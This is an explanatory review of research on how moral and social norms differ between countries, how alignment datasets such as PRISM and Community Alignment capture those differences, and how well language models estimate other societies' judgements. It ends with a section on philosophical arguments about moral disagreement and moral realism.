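A reward model can learn only from comparisons between replies that people were shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. One community prefers a reply that offers comfort through faith, while another prefers a secular reply about healing taking time. If the chatbot almost never produces the religious reply, people in both communities will choose among secular ones. Their choices may show which wording they like, but the dataset will not show that they disagree about religious replies.

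Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt. The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ, but often only in phrasing. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, all four of its answers began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is, did not reliably produce answers that expressed a wider range of values.

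Only 15% of sets of four answers included at least one traditional answer, and 30% included at least one survival answer. If the chance of a traditional answer were the same for every prompt, it would be about 4% per answer (1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.15). Developers would then need about 23 answers to each prompt to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, and few people would read that many before choosing.

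To solve this, the researchers asked one model for all four answers at once and told it to make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value. With the new instruction, one of GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinator suggested spending five minutes on the task, while another defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation.

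To test whether this helps models learn, Zhang and colleagues gave the judge one of the four values and had it choose the answer to each PRISM prompt that best expressed that value. They then trained models on those choices using direct preference optimisation, which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the judge rated a small Llama model as expressing the value better after training than before. A result of 50% means no improvement.

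| Value to learn | Separate answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Deliberately different answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Deliberately different answers from one model thus taught all four values better than PRISM's answers from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues report an improvement for every value and training method, but their results contain an exception for survival values when they showed the small model ten examples instead of retraining it. The new answers improved how it expressed those values in only 43% of cases, compared with 49% for PRISM's.

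The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn a consistent preference, but not that the judge's idea of traditional values matches other people's. The experiment also tested only values on the two dimensions picked in advance. The new answers may also cover other disagreements, and Zhang and colleagues give some examples, but they acknowledge that their evidence for this is weaker.

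### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries during 2025. Participants chose among four answers to each message and wrote most of the messages themselves. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. Participants explained 44% of their choices.

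At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so their preferences can be compared directly. In PRISM, only one person judged each set of answers, so a difference between two people could always come from the different answers they saw. A typical participant also made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. Those 67 comparisons show individual preferences better than the survey's roughly three choices per dimension.

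The people who made these comparisons were less representative than those in the survey. Everyone needed some English, even to judge answers in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English. In India, 69% of participants were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 often had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues drew a subset of 2,215 people roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

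The prepared prompts also avoided some of the topics on which countries are most likely to differ. The team used a model to write them and ruled out politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. Participants could raise these subjects in their own messages, but then different people would judge different answers.

### Offensive and unsafe content

Content moderation is more a matter of norms than of taste, because raters decide whether a remark is acceptable. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The countries were grouped into eight regions, each with at least 500 participants. Each participant rated 40 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Participants also completed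 a questionnaire on six moral concerns, based on moral foundations theory.

Ratings differed substantially between regions, and people's moral values helped to explain the differences. The researchers highlight China, Brazil and Egypt, where participants gave significantly different ratings. But they deliberately chose comments that were likely to divide people. They picked half of them mainly because earlier raters had disagreed about whether they were toxic, and another 40% because they mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. The surveys of everyday norms used a selection of behaviours that was biased towards agreement, so neither kind of study shows how much people would agree about typical comments or conduct.

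All the comments were in English, and participants had to report a high level of English. An Egyptian participant might react differently to the same insult in Arabic. Participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand about 6% of the comments, compared with only about 2% for those in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-influenced countries of East Asia. Americans are unlikely to have understood English slang less well, so some people elsewhere may have guessed instead of admitting they were unsure, which would make their ratings less reliable.

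Answering habits could also explain part of the link with moral values. Davani and colleagues sorted participants into six groups by their answers to the moral questionnaire, and one group agreed most with every kind of concern. Some of its members may care deeply about all six concerns, but others may just favour the high end of any scale, and so would also rate more comments as extremely offensive, whatever their morals. A further difficulty is that one country cannot represent all the cultures of its region, as *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), a related study, warns.

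Less is known about how countries differ over unsafe answers from AI systems. Zhang and colleagues mention the Aya red-teaming dataset, which separates prompts in eight languages into those considered harmful everywhere and those considered harmful only in a particular culture. These labels reflect a belief that some standards of harm are local, but they don't measure how much people in different countries agree about the same prompt.

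### OpenAI's public-input exercise

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public preferences with the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. Around a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. As in Community Alignment, most of the answers came from a model instructed to express different opinions. Participants did not read the Model Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec's rules, and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings.

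People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. It was lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Similarly, in the values surveys, people in different countries agree more about honesty than about sex. However, OpenAI published no breakdown by country, so its result shows only how often a mixed group agreed with one company's rules. If 90% of Americans' judgements matched the model's and only 75% of everyone else's did, the average could still be 80%.

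The model that applied the Model Spec's rules may also have raised the rules' measured agreement with public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained this model on human preference data. Where the rules are vague, the model could have filled the gaps with what people tend to like, which would make the Model Spec seem closer to public opinion than its text is.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same exercise, shows more of the disagreement. It contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts, all rated or written by participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted an answer without moral or religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or the harm to women. A shorter version of the dataset has up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per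 prompt. For this question, it kept criteria asking for a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality but dropped those asking for religious context.

Scores based on these criteria predicted which of two answers an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time, but matched participants' combined ranking for about 75% of pairs. Combining rankings cancels out much of the disagreement between people, which makes preferences look more predictable. Accuracy for individuals was similar among 297 new participants from 31 countries, but Hitzig and colleagues, like OpenAI, did not report results by country.

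They warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. In one prompt, a parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The shorter version requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Acceptance of homosexuality is among the judgements on which countries differ most, so a nationally representative sample from Pakistan or Ethiopia would probably not choose that criterion.

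## How well language models estimate other societies' judgements

When nobody has collected ratings or comparisons in a country, developers who want a chatbot to suit its people can ask a language model how people there would answer a survey. This is cheaper than running the survey, and it is plausible because models learn from text written in and about nearly every country. Researchers have tested the method on societies whose answers they already have.

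### A good result for the United States

The most favourable evidence comes from one country, the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used the 2023 American ratings of 37 behaviours, each in 15 situations. About 40 people rated each of the 555 combinations from 0 to 9, and four models estimated the average ratings. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the actual averages, GPT-4.5's for 89% and GPT-5's for 91%.

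The researchers also compared the models with the 555 people who had supplied the ratings. GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the group's mean ratings by 0.68 points on average, less than any participant's ratings did. Participants could give only whole-number ratings, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers. Each model still came closer to the group's mean than at least 96% of participants.

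This comparison favours the models, because participants gave their own opinions rather than predicting the average. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), compared six models with 320 people who did try to estimate the average. The models clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme ratings, as if everyone would find an act either perfectly fine or completely wrong.

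The American ratings may have been in the models' training data, but some errors are too large for the models to have simply memorised the ratings. GPT-4.5 rated the acceptability of reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants thought of hymns and scripture, and that the model treated reading as a private activity that interrupts the service. All four models also rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable.

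Such shared errors limit what developers can gain by combining models. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged 0.49. If four models make equally large errors that correlate at 0.49, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error by about 21%, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring the total reduction above 30%. In the 2026 study, averaging the models' estimates helped little, while averaging people's estimates helped a great deal because different people make different mistakes. Combining people with models worked best. Agreement among several models about a society is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent observers.

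### The same test in 90 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, repeated the test with the Global Study's ratings of 150 situated behaviours. They asked models to estimate the average rating people in a named society would give, on the same scale from −2.5 to 2.5. After exploring GPT-5's estimates, they registered two predictions and tested them on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

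A model can get either the pattern or the size of cultural differences wrong. Suppose three societies rate an act −1, 0 and 1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4 has the right pattern, with a correlation of 1, but its differences are only 40% as large as the real ones. A model that estimates 0, −1 and 1 has differences of the right size but swaps the first two societies, so its correlation is 0.5. Eriksson and his co-authors calculated both measures for each situated behaviour, then averaged each across behaviours.

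| Model | Size of estimated differences between societies, compared with the survey | Correlation across societies, for the same act | Correlation across acts, within the same society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models therefore do well at ranking acts within a society but poorly at ranking societies on the same act. Both results can be explained by the fact that societies rank everyday acts similarly. People nearly everywhere think shouting at a funeral is worse than talking in a park, so a model can score well in most societies by applying the same ranking to all of them, but that ranking contains no information about how Ethiopia differs from Sweden.

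To judge whether the estimates are good enough to use as labels, one can compare them with a very simple method, which is to give every society the world average for each act. The size of a model's errors, relative to that method, depends on the two measures:

relative squared error = 1 + size² − 2 × size × correlation

Here, size is the first column of the table written as a fraction, and a result of 1 means the model does no better than the world average. The table's figures give about 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.98 for the two GPT models and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over 150 acts and assumes that each model's general leniency or strictness has already been corrected. But it suggests that a developer who knew the world averages would gain very little by adding a model's estimates of how each society differs from them.

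The calculation also shows that the weak correlations are a more serious problem than the small differences. Scaling up the estimates until their differences were as large as the survey's would raise the relative squared error to between 1.3 and 1.5, because it would enlarge the errors along with the correct information.

Some of the mismatch comes from the survey, which had only about 54 ratings per act in a typical society. Correcting for random sampling error raises the models' estimated differences to 47–54% of the real size and the correlations to 0.26–0.40. The correction does not remove errors that affect a society's whole sample, so some of the differences the models missed may reflect how carefully people in each society answered.

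The poor results do not seem to be due to the large number of students in the Global Study. When Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students in 54 societies, its estimates had a correlation of 0.30 with the students' own ratings, almost the same as the 0.28 for people in general.

The models were even less reliable about the past. Researchers asked them to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier in the 26 societies that Gelfand's team had also surveyed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates of how the ratings of acts had changed correlated with the surveyed changes at 0.46. For the other three models, the correlations were between 0.00 and 0.24, and they were close to zero when headphones, whose growing acceptance is well known, were excluded. A developer therefore could not safely use these models to update an old survey.

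### Kissing, flirting and ordinary talk

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was similar for the other models.

In general, correlations were higher for acts that people considered vulgar, even after the researchers accounted for how much societies differed on each act. The researchers suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, so the training data contain more about them. Many books and travel guides mention where couples should not kiss in public, but few would discuss how different countries view reading a newspaper in a restaurant. This explanation is provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours. If it is correct, a developer who tests a model on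 well-known taboos will probably overestimate how well it estimates judgements of ordinary conduct.

Estimates also tended to be more accurate for richer and more developed societies. The correlation between error and the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. Most of this correlation disappeared when the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between acts. All four models gave more extreme ratings than people did, with 33–58% more variation between acts, so their errors were bound to be larger in societies whose average ratings stayed near the middle. Ratings near the middle could reflect either real norms or careless answers.

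Better estimates for developed countries therefore do not prove that models know more about them. When measured by how much of a society's surveyed difference from the world average they captured, the models did better in Asia than in the West. However, the estimates for the Asian societies were imprecise, and even there the models captured less than half of each difference on average.

### Asking in the local language

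Models might estimate other societies' judgements better when prompted in languages other than English. Eriksson and his co-authors tested this with 30 situated behaviours in 16 societies, using the survey's own translations. Correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimated differences between societies grew but remained smaller than the real ones.

The extra differences often did not match the real ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 was prompted in local languages, its estimated differences grew from 41% to 82% of the real size, but their correlation with the real differences rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a particularly clear test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the differences between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

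In *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) used language to represent country. They put civic and moral questions to one multilingual model in several languages and compared its answers with the values surveys. The answers varied by language, but not in the way that moral views differ between countries, and they matched the surveys best in WEIRD countries. On personal and bioethical questions, the answers clustered around the values of WEIRD countries, while on political violence they varied more widely than people's views do. On offences against civic duty, the answers were strict and varied little between countries. The model therefore did not make societies look more alike on every topic.

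### What models answer when nobody names a society

Most users do not tell a chatbot which society's norms to apply, so its default judgements matter. Eriksson and his co-authors had each model rate the 150 situated behaviours without naming a society, then compared these ratings with the model's estimates for each of the 90 societies. The default ratings from GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were closest to their estimates for the United States. Those from Claude Opus 4.6 were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. Each model's default ratings differed from its American estimates by an average of only 0.11 to 0.20 points.

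But these defaults were not especially close to Americans' survey answers. In rankings of societies by how close their survey answers were to each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The models' defaults therefore resemble their estimates of American norms more than they resemble Americans' actual norms. The models' estimates for the United States were also not typical of their estimates for other societies, so the match does not simply mean that the US estimates are close to average.

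Naming a society usually makes a language model's estimates of its judgements less biased. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test in 107 countries in which naming the culture reduced bias for 71–81% of them and brought no improvement for the rest.

### Moral values in 48 countries

Similar problems appear when models estimate broad moral concerns. For *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail and her co-authors asked several older versions of GPT about the average person in each of 48 countries. They compared the answers with a survey that asked more than 90,000 people about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The models tended to overestimate how much people valued care and underestimate how much they valued purity. They also overestimated people's overall moral concern in some Western countries,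 such as Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stereotyping was especially strong for the Middle East.

The error in overall moral concern is hard to interpret. If Nigerians and Indonesians tend to give higher ratings to any statement, their survey scores will be higher than a model would predict for every kind of concern, even if the model is right about their values. This tendency less easily explains why the models overestimated care and underestimated purity, because the same people rated both.

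The result for purity may be compatible with the newer models' success on kissing and flirting, even though objections to vulgarity are linked to purity. A model can underestimate concern about purity in nearly every country and still identify which countries are most concerned about it. The two studies also tested different models, so newer versions of GPT may have improved.

### Why one test gives 0.90 and another 0.27

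Some tests seem to contradict these results. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) asked 20 models to estimate how justifiable people in 55 countries consider 19 kinds of conduct, and compared the estimates with the World Values Survey. They told each model to recall a country's norms about a topic, reason about them and give a score, and they averaged the scores from five attempts. The correlation with the survey was 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Both models are much older than those with correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 across the 90 societies.

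Mohammadi and his co-authors calculated one correlation over all 1,045 combinations of country and topic. Much of the variation lies between topics, because people nearly everywhere condemn stealing more than divorce. If topics accounted for 80% of the variation, a model that gave every country the world average for each topic would have a correlation of 0.89 (the square root of 0.8) without any information about individual countries. A correlation of 0.90 could therefore reflect good knowledge of countries or hardly any. The fairest comparison is with the within-society correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 in the study of 90 societies, because differences between acts raise that figure too.

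The values survey may also be easier for models because of its topics. Cultural differences over homosexuality and divorce, like those over kissing in public, are large and widely discussed. Models may actually know more about these topics than about talking on a bus, but a single correlation across all topics cannot show how much more.

Mohammadi and colleagues found a large gap between regions, with average correlations of 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere. The models may have less information about non-Western countries. Errors of the same size also lower the correlation more when a country's averages cover a narrow range, as they will if people there condemn almost everything on the list.

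Models can also rank differently when researchers measure the size of the errors instead of the correlation. In the study of 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest correlation across societies but also the smallest average error, 0.68 points compared with 0.85 to 0.93 for the others. All the models estimated lower ratings than people gave, by an average of 0.19 points for Claude and 0.64 for GPT-5.4. In the American study, GPT-5's estimates correlated best with people's ratings, but GPT-4.5's were closest to them.

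| Intended use | What the test should measure |
|---|---|
| Choosing the less objectionable of two acts in one society | Correlation across acts within that society |
| Deciding whether an act is acceptable there | Error in the level of the rating |
| Deciding where people object to an act most | Correlation across societies for that act |
| Predicting how much people there disagree | Match with the full range of their answers |

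The results so far all concern averages, so they don't test the last of these uses. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found that people judging situations in their own country disagreed considerably. They argue that measuring how well a model matches the majority view is different from measuring how well it matches people's uncertainty.

### Turning survey answers into training data

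Since models have trouble guessing people's views, another approach starts with what people have said. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used the joint World Values Survey and European Values Study dataset to create synthetic preferences, which are invented choices between chatbot answers. They selected 100 people from each of 20 countries to match the population by sex, age and education. Of the 59 groups of survey questions, they kept the 41 that concern how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing.

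For each person and group of questions, a language model used the person's answers and background to write five situations in which that person might ask a chatbot for advice, each with an answer the person should prefer and one they should reject. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred answer advises against it. A second step lengthened the answers to resemble a chatbot's. Agarwal and his co-authors reported about 500,000 comparisons in total, although five for each of 41 question groups and 2,000 people would make 410,000.

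The synthetic comparisons are best seen as predictions from people's real opinions, because no one actually made these choices. When the researchers checked 50 of them, 98% were consistent with the person's survey answers. But someone who tells an interviewer that a practice is never justifiable may still prefer a balanced chatbot answer about it, and stated wishes were also a poor guide to choices in PRISM.

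The researchers used the data to train a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested each version on 900 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to give bonuses equally or by merit. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, an earlier survey of middle managers in 62 societies. The error is the average distance between the model's scores and the country's.

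Training reduced the error by 15.7% for Japan and by up to 27.7% for India, compared with the original model. Telling the original model where the user lived reduced it by 1.4–6.3%, which was not statistically significant. Training on Community Alignment helped moderately for India but not for Brazil. The survey answers themselves seem to matter, since training on about 5,000 Indian comparisons based on them reduced the error by 18.1%, while training on the same number based on invented personas reduced it by only 7.0%.

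Much of the improvement must come from a change that all five versions of the model share, rather than from learning what distinguishes one country from another. The nine scores of two countries differed by an average of 0.494 points, but those of the models trained for them differed by only 0.089, about 18% as much. For India, training reduced the error from 1.304 to 0.943. A model that differed from the Indian one by 0.089 would have an error of at most 1.032 for India, still 21% lower than the original model's. A model trained for Japan or Brazil would therefore probably have achieved most of the improvement for India.

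The training method accounts for part of this similarity. Agarwal and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, as in the experiments with PRISM's prompts. When they instead trained models to imitate only the preferred answers, the models kept up to 30% of the differences between countries.

The automated scores also have two weaknesses. GPT-5 Mini was one of three models that wrote the training data, so it may have given higher scores to text that expressed cultural values the way its own output does. The target scores came from managers, whose values may differ from those of the wider population.

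The researchers therefore also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. Participants chose the answer more typical of values in their country, not the one they liked better.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| A model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

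The figures are the estimated chances that people would choose the answer from the model trained on survey data. The two results for Brazil and the overall result against Community Alignment were not clearly better than chance. The researchers used only the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so people would probably notice less difference between typical answers. About three quarters of the participants in India were men, and about three quarters were under 30. Their judgements show what a mostly young, mostly male group of Indians thinks is typical of India, which may be a stereotype.

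### How answers can reveal a person's country

To check whether the synthetic comparisons preserved the differences between countries, Agarwal and his co-authors first measured how accurately the original survey answers could be used to identify a person's country. They trained a simple statistical classifier on 111 features of the answers from 100 people in each of the five countries. It identified the right country for 89.4% of people, compared with 20% by chance. A classifier trained on the synthetic comparisons was right for 78.0%. This high accuracy is consistent with the finding that most variation in values lies within countries.

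On any single question, people in different countries overlap a great deal. In the earlier example of two societies with a between-society share of 10%, a single answer is enough to tell which of the two a person comes from only 63% of the time. But each further question adds a little evidence. If all the questions separate the societies equally well, and a person's answer to one does not help to predict their answer to another, accuracy rises quickly:

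| Number of questions | Correct guesses between the two societies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 40 | 98% |

In practice, accuracy would rise more slowly, because someone who accepts divorce is also more likely to accept abortion, so the second answer adds less new evidence. Choosing among five countries is also harder than choosing between two. But the researchers picked five countries from different parts of the world, and people from neighbouring countries would probably be harder to classify.

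A classifier can also identify people from one country partly by differences that have nothing to do with values. They may tend to choose the middle of a scale, or a translation may change how they understand a question.

Knowing a person's country helps only a little in predicting their answer to any one question, even though a hundred of their answers would easily reveal where they live. If differences between societies account for 10% of the variance in answers to a question, knowing the country removes only that 10%. A model could therefore learn to sound recognisably Indian or Japanese and still be wrong about what many individual Indians or Japanese think.

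## Whether widespread agreement makes a judgement right

Surveys and experiments can show how far societies agree, but not whether the judgements they agree on are correct. Moral philosophers have long debated that question, usually by asking what disagreement implies. They mainly challenge moral realism, the view that some moral judgements are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. If realism is correct, a whole society can be wrong about slavery, just as it can about the age of the Earth.

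### Mackie's argument from relativity

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), John Mackie held that there are no objective moral facts. One of his reasons was the variety of moral codes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the argument, which has four steps:

1. Moral codes differ between societies and periods, and moral beliefs differ between groups and classes within a society.
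2. Disagreement alone does not show that there is no truth to find, because scientists disagree too.
3. Scientists disagree because they are speculating from inadequate evidence. Moral codes seem to differ because people approve of the way they already live. People approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round.
4. This explains the variety better than the theory that everyone perceives the same objective values but most people perceive them very badly.

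People often confuse this with a cruder argument that skips the last three steps. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, gives an example: the ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible, we think it wrong, so there is no objective truth about slavery. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the Greeks may have been mistaken. The disagreement shows only that no truth about slavery has always been universally accepted.

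Mackie's conclusion does not follow from the last step of his argument. People could approve of monogamy because they live monogamously whether or not monogamy is objectively good, so his explanation is compatible with realism. It shows only that the variety of moral codes does not support realism. But it may also weaken a common argument for realism, that people have come to agree on some questions, such as slavery, because they discovered the truth. If changes in how people live explain this agreement equally well, the agreement is not evidence of a discovery.

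### Shared principles and different facts

Realists reply that people who share a principle can reach different verdicts because their circumstances differ. Suppose two societies both think marriage rules should ensure support for women and children. One has lost many young men in a war and permits polygamy, while the other has not and forbids it. Each could accept that the other's rule is right for the other's situation.

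People may also disagree about the facts. Two people who want to save as many innocent lives as possible will disagree about the death penalty if only one believes that it deters murder. Beliefs about the soul can divide people in the same way. Mackie knew of the reply that circumstances differ but gave it little weight.

An imaginative philosopher can derive almost any two conflicting verdicts from a principle as broad as promoting human welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) points out that the appeal to shared principles succeeds only if they are the best explanation of the disagreement, not just a possible one.

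### What would count as fundamental disagreement

A moral disagreement is fundamental, or "radical", if it would persist in ideal circumstances, where both sides know the relevant facts, reason well, are free from bias and self-interest, and judge the same act in the same situation. People could disagree fundamentally without holding opposite principles, for example by weighing the same concerns differently.

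Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), argues that such disagreement is very hard to establish. One difficulty is that the existence of a custom does not prove that people approve of it. Moody-Adams builds on Mary Midgley's discussion of *tsujigiri*, the samurai custom of trying out a new sword on a chance passer-by. The custom may show what samurai could get away with and what others had resigned themselves to, rather than what their society thought permissible. Most cultures also contain dissenters, so an observer has to decide whose views represent the culture.

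Moody-Adams adds that even the most serious moral disagreements take place against a background of agreement. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued for a similar conclusion based on how translation works. If speakers of another language seemed to disagree with us about nearly everything they called a "tree", we would suspect that we had mistranslated the word. Davidson thought the same was true of "wrong". His critics answer that "wrong" may be more like "amusing", a word we can translate confidently even when people laugh at very different things.

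John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) think some disagreements would probably persist under ideal conditions. Their best-known case is the American South, where certain kinds of violence are more common among non-Hispanic white people than among those in the North. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attribute this to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many settlers in the South were descended from herders, for whom a reputation for violent retaliation helped deter cattle theft.

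Suppose one man insults another in a bar and the second man hits him. A Southerner thinks the blow was justified, and a Northerner thinks it was wrong. If their disagreement is fundamental, both know all the relevant facts, including what the first man said and how much the blow hurt, but disagree about how much an insult matters. Doris and Plakias favour this reading because they see no obvious ignorance or bias that could explain the difference.

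On the other reading, the Southerner believes that a man who lets an insult pass invites worse treatment later, and the Northerner doesn't. Both may accept that force is justified to prevent serious harm, and disagree only about whether the blow would prevent any. The herding history fits this reading well, since retaliation once protected people's property. Alternatively, the Southerner might change his mind after comparing this judgement with his other convictions, for example that a punishment should fit the offence.

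A researcher could try to decide between these readings by asking both men whether the blow would be justified if letting the insult pass carried no risk. If they still disagreed, beliefs about deterrence could not fully explain why. But their disagreement would not show that they had reflected enough, and philosophers dispute what good reflection requires and whether anger at an insult distorts judgement or informs it. Doris and Plakias call their own conclusion tentative. Southerners and Northerners also differ more in behaviour than in reported attitudes, so some of the difference may lie in how readily people act on anger rather than in what they think is right.

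### When agreement is evidence of truth

Many people seem to take consensus as a sign of objectivity. In experiments described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people were more likely to think a moral question had one correct answer if they believed others agreed about it. They were also more likely to think this about robbery than about abortion.

Whether a consensus deserves trust depends on how people reached it. Suppose a moral question has a correct yes-or-no answer, yes and no are equally likely to be right at the outset, and ten societies all give the same answer.

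| How the ten societies reached their verdict | Odds that it is correct |
|---|---|
| Independently, each with a 60% chance of being right | 58 to 1 |
| All inherited it from one society with a 60% chance of being right | 3 to 2 |
| Independently, each with a 50% chance of being right | 1 to 1 |
| Independently, each with a 40% chance of being right | 1 to 58 |

In the first case, each additional society that agrees multiplies the odds by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), so ten societies multiply them by about 58 (1.5 to the power of ten). Agreement among independent and reasonably well-informed judges is therefore strong evidence, even if each judge is only slightly better than chance. Galton's problem arises here too, since ten societies that inherited their verdict from one ancestor provide no more evidence than one. If judges tend to be wrong, their agreement is a reason to believe the opposite.

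Societies may tend to misjudge a practice when the people whose views count benefit from it. If 90% of a population is free and approves of slavery, while the other 10% is enslaved and rejects it, a survey will find 90% approval. Leaving out the enslaved people would raise approval to 100% but make the evidence worse, because they know most about what slavery is like. Ten slaveholding societies could all approve of slavery without any contact with one another, because their free citizens had the same interest in it. The same problem can affect the evidence from ethnographers who found people praising seven kinds of cooperation. For example, a society's praise for bravery in war may not take its enemies' views into account.

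Agreement can be reliable even when it comes from common interests. People everywhere have possessions to lose, which could explain why they condemn theft even if theft were not objectively wrong. But if moral rules are right because they help people live together, the fact that a rule serves everyone's interests is a reason to accept it. It then matters whether the rule serves everyone or only the people who were asked.

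### Street's evolutionary argument

Human beings also share an evolutionary history, which may have led them to the same judgements whether or not these are true. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) lists six judgements that people in many cultures accept. They include the judgements that we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers, and that we have reason to treat well those who treat us well and to shun or punish those who deliberately do harm. Creatures that believed the opposite would have neglected their offspring, rewarded their attackers and so left fewer descendants.

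Street argues that natural selection shaped simple tendencies, such as feeling drawn to help someone who has helped us, rather than whole moral beliefs. These tendencies then strongly influenced the judgements people formed. If humans had evolved more like lions, she suggests, men might feel called upon to kill other men's offspring, and human morality would look very different. She admits that these evolutionary claims are partly speculative.

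She then asks realists how natural selection relates to the independent moral truths they believe in. If they say there is no relation, then relying on evolved judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. Careful reflection would not correct these judgements, because we can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, which natural selection has also shaped. Agreement between societies would then be no evidence of moral truth, as in the third row of the table.

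Realists can instead say that evolution favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street objects that there is a simpler explanation. Parents who felt that they should care for their children did so, and therefore had more surviving descendants, whether or not the feeling was true. This explanation also shows why people make these particular judgements and not others.

Street argues against realism. She thinks moral truths depend on what people value, and that someone who accepts this can also accept the evolutionary story without concluding that most moral judgements are false.

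### Realist replies

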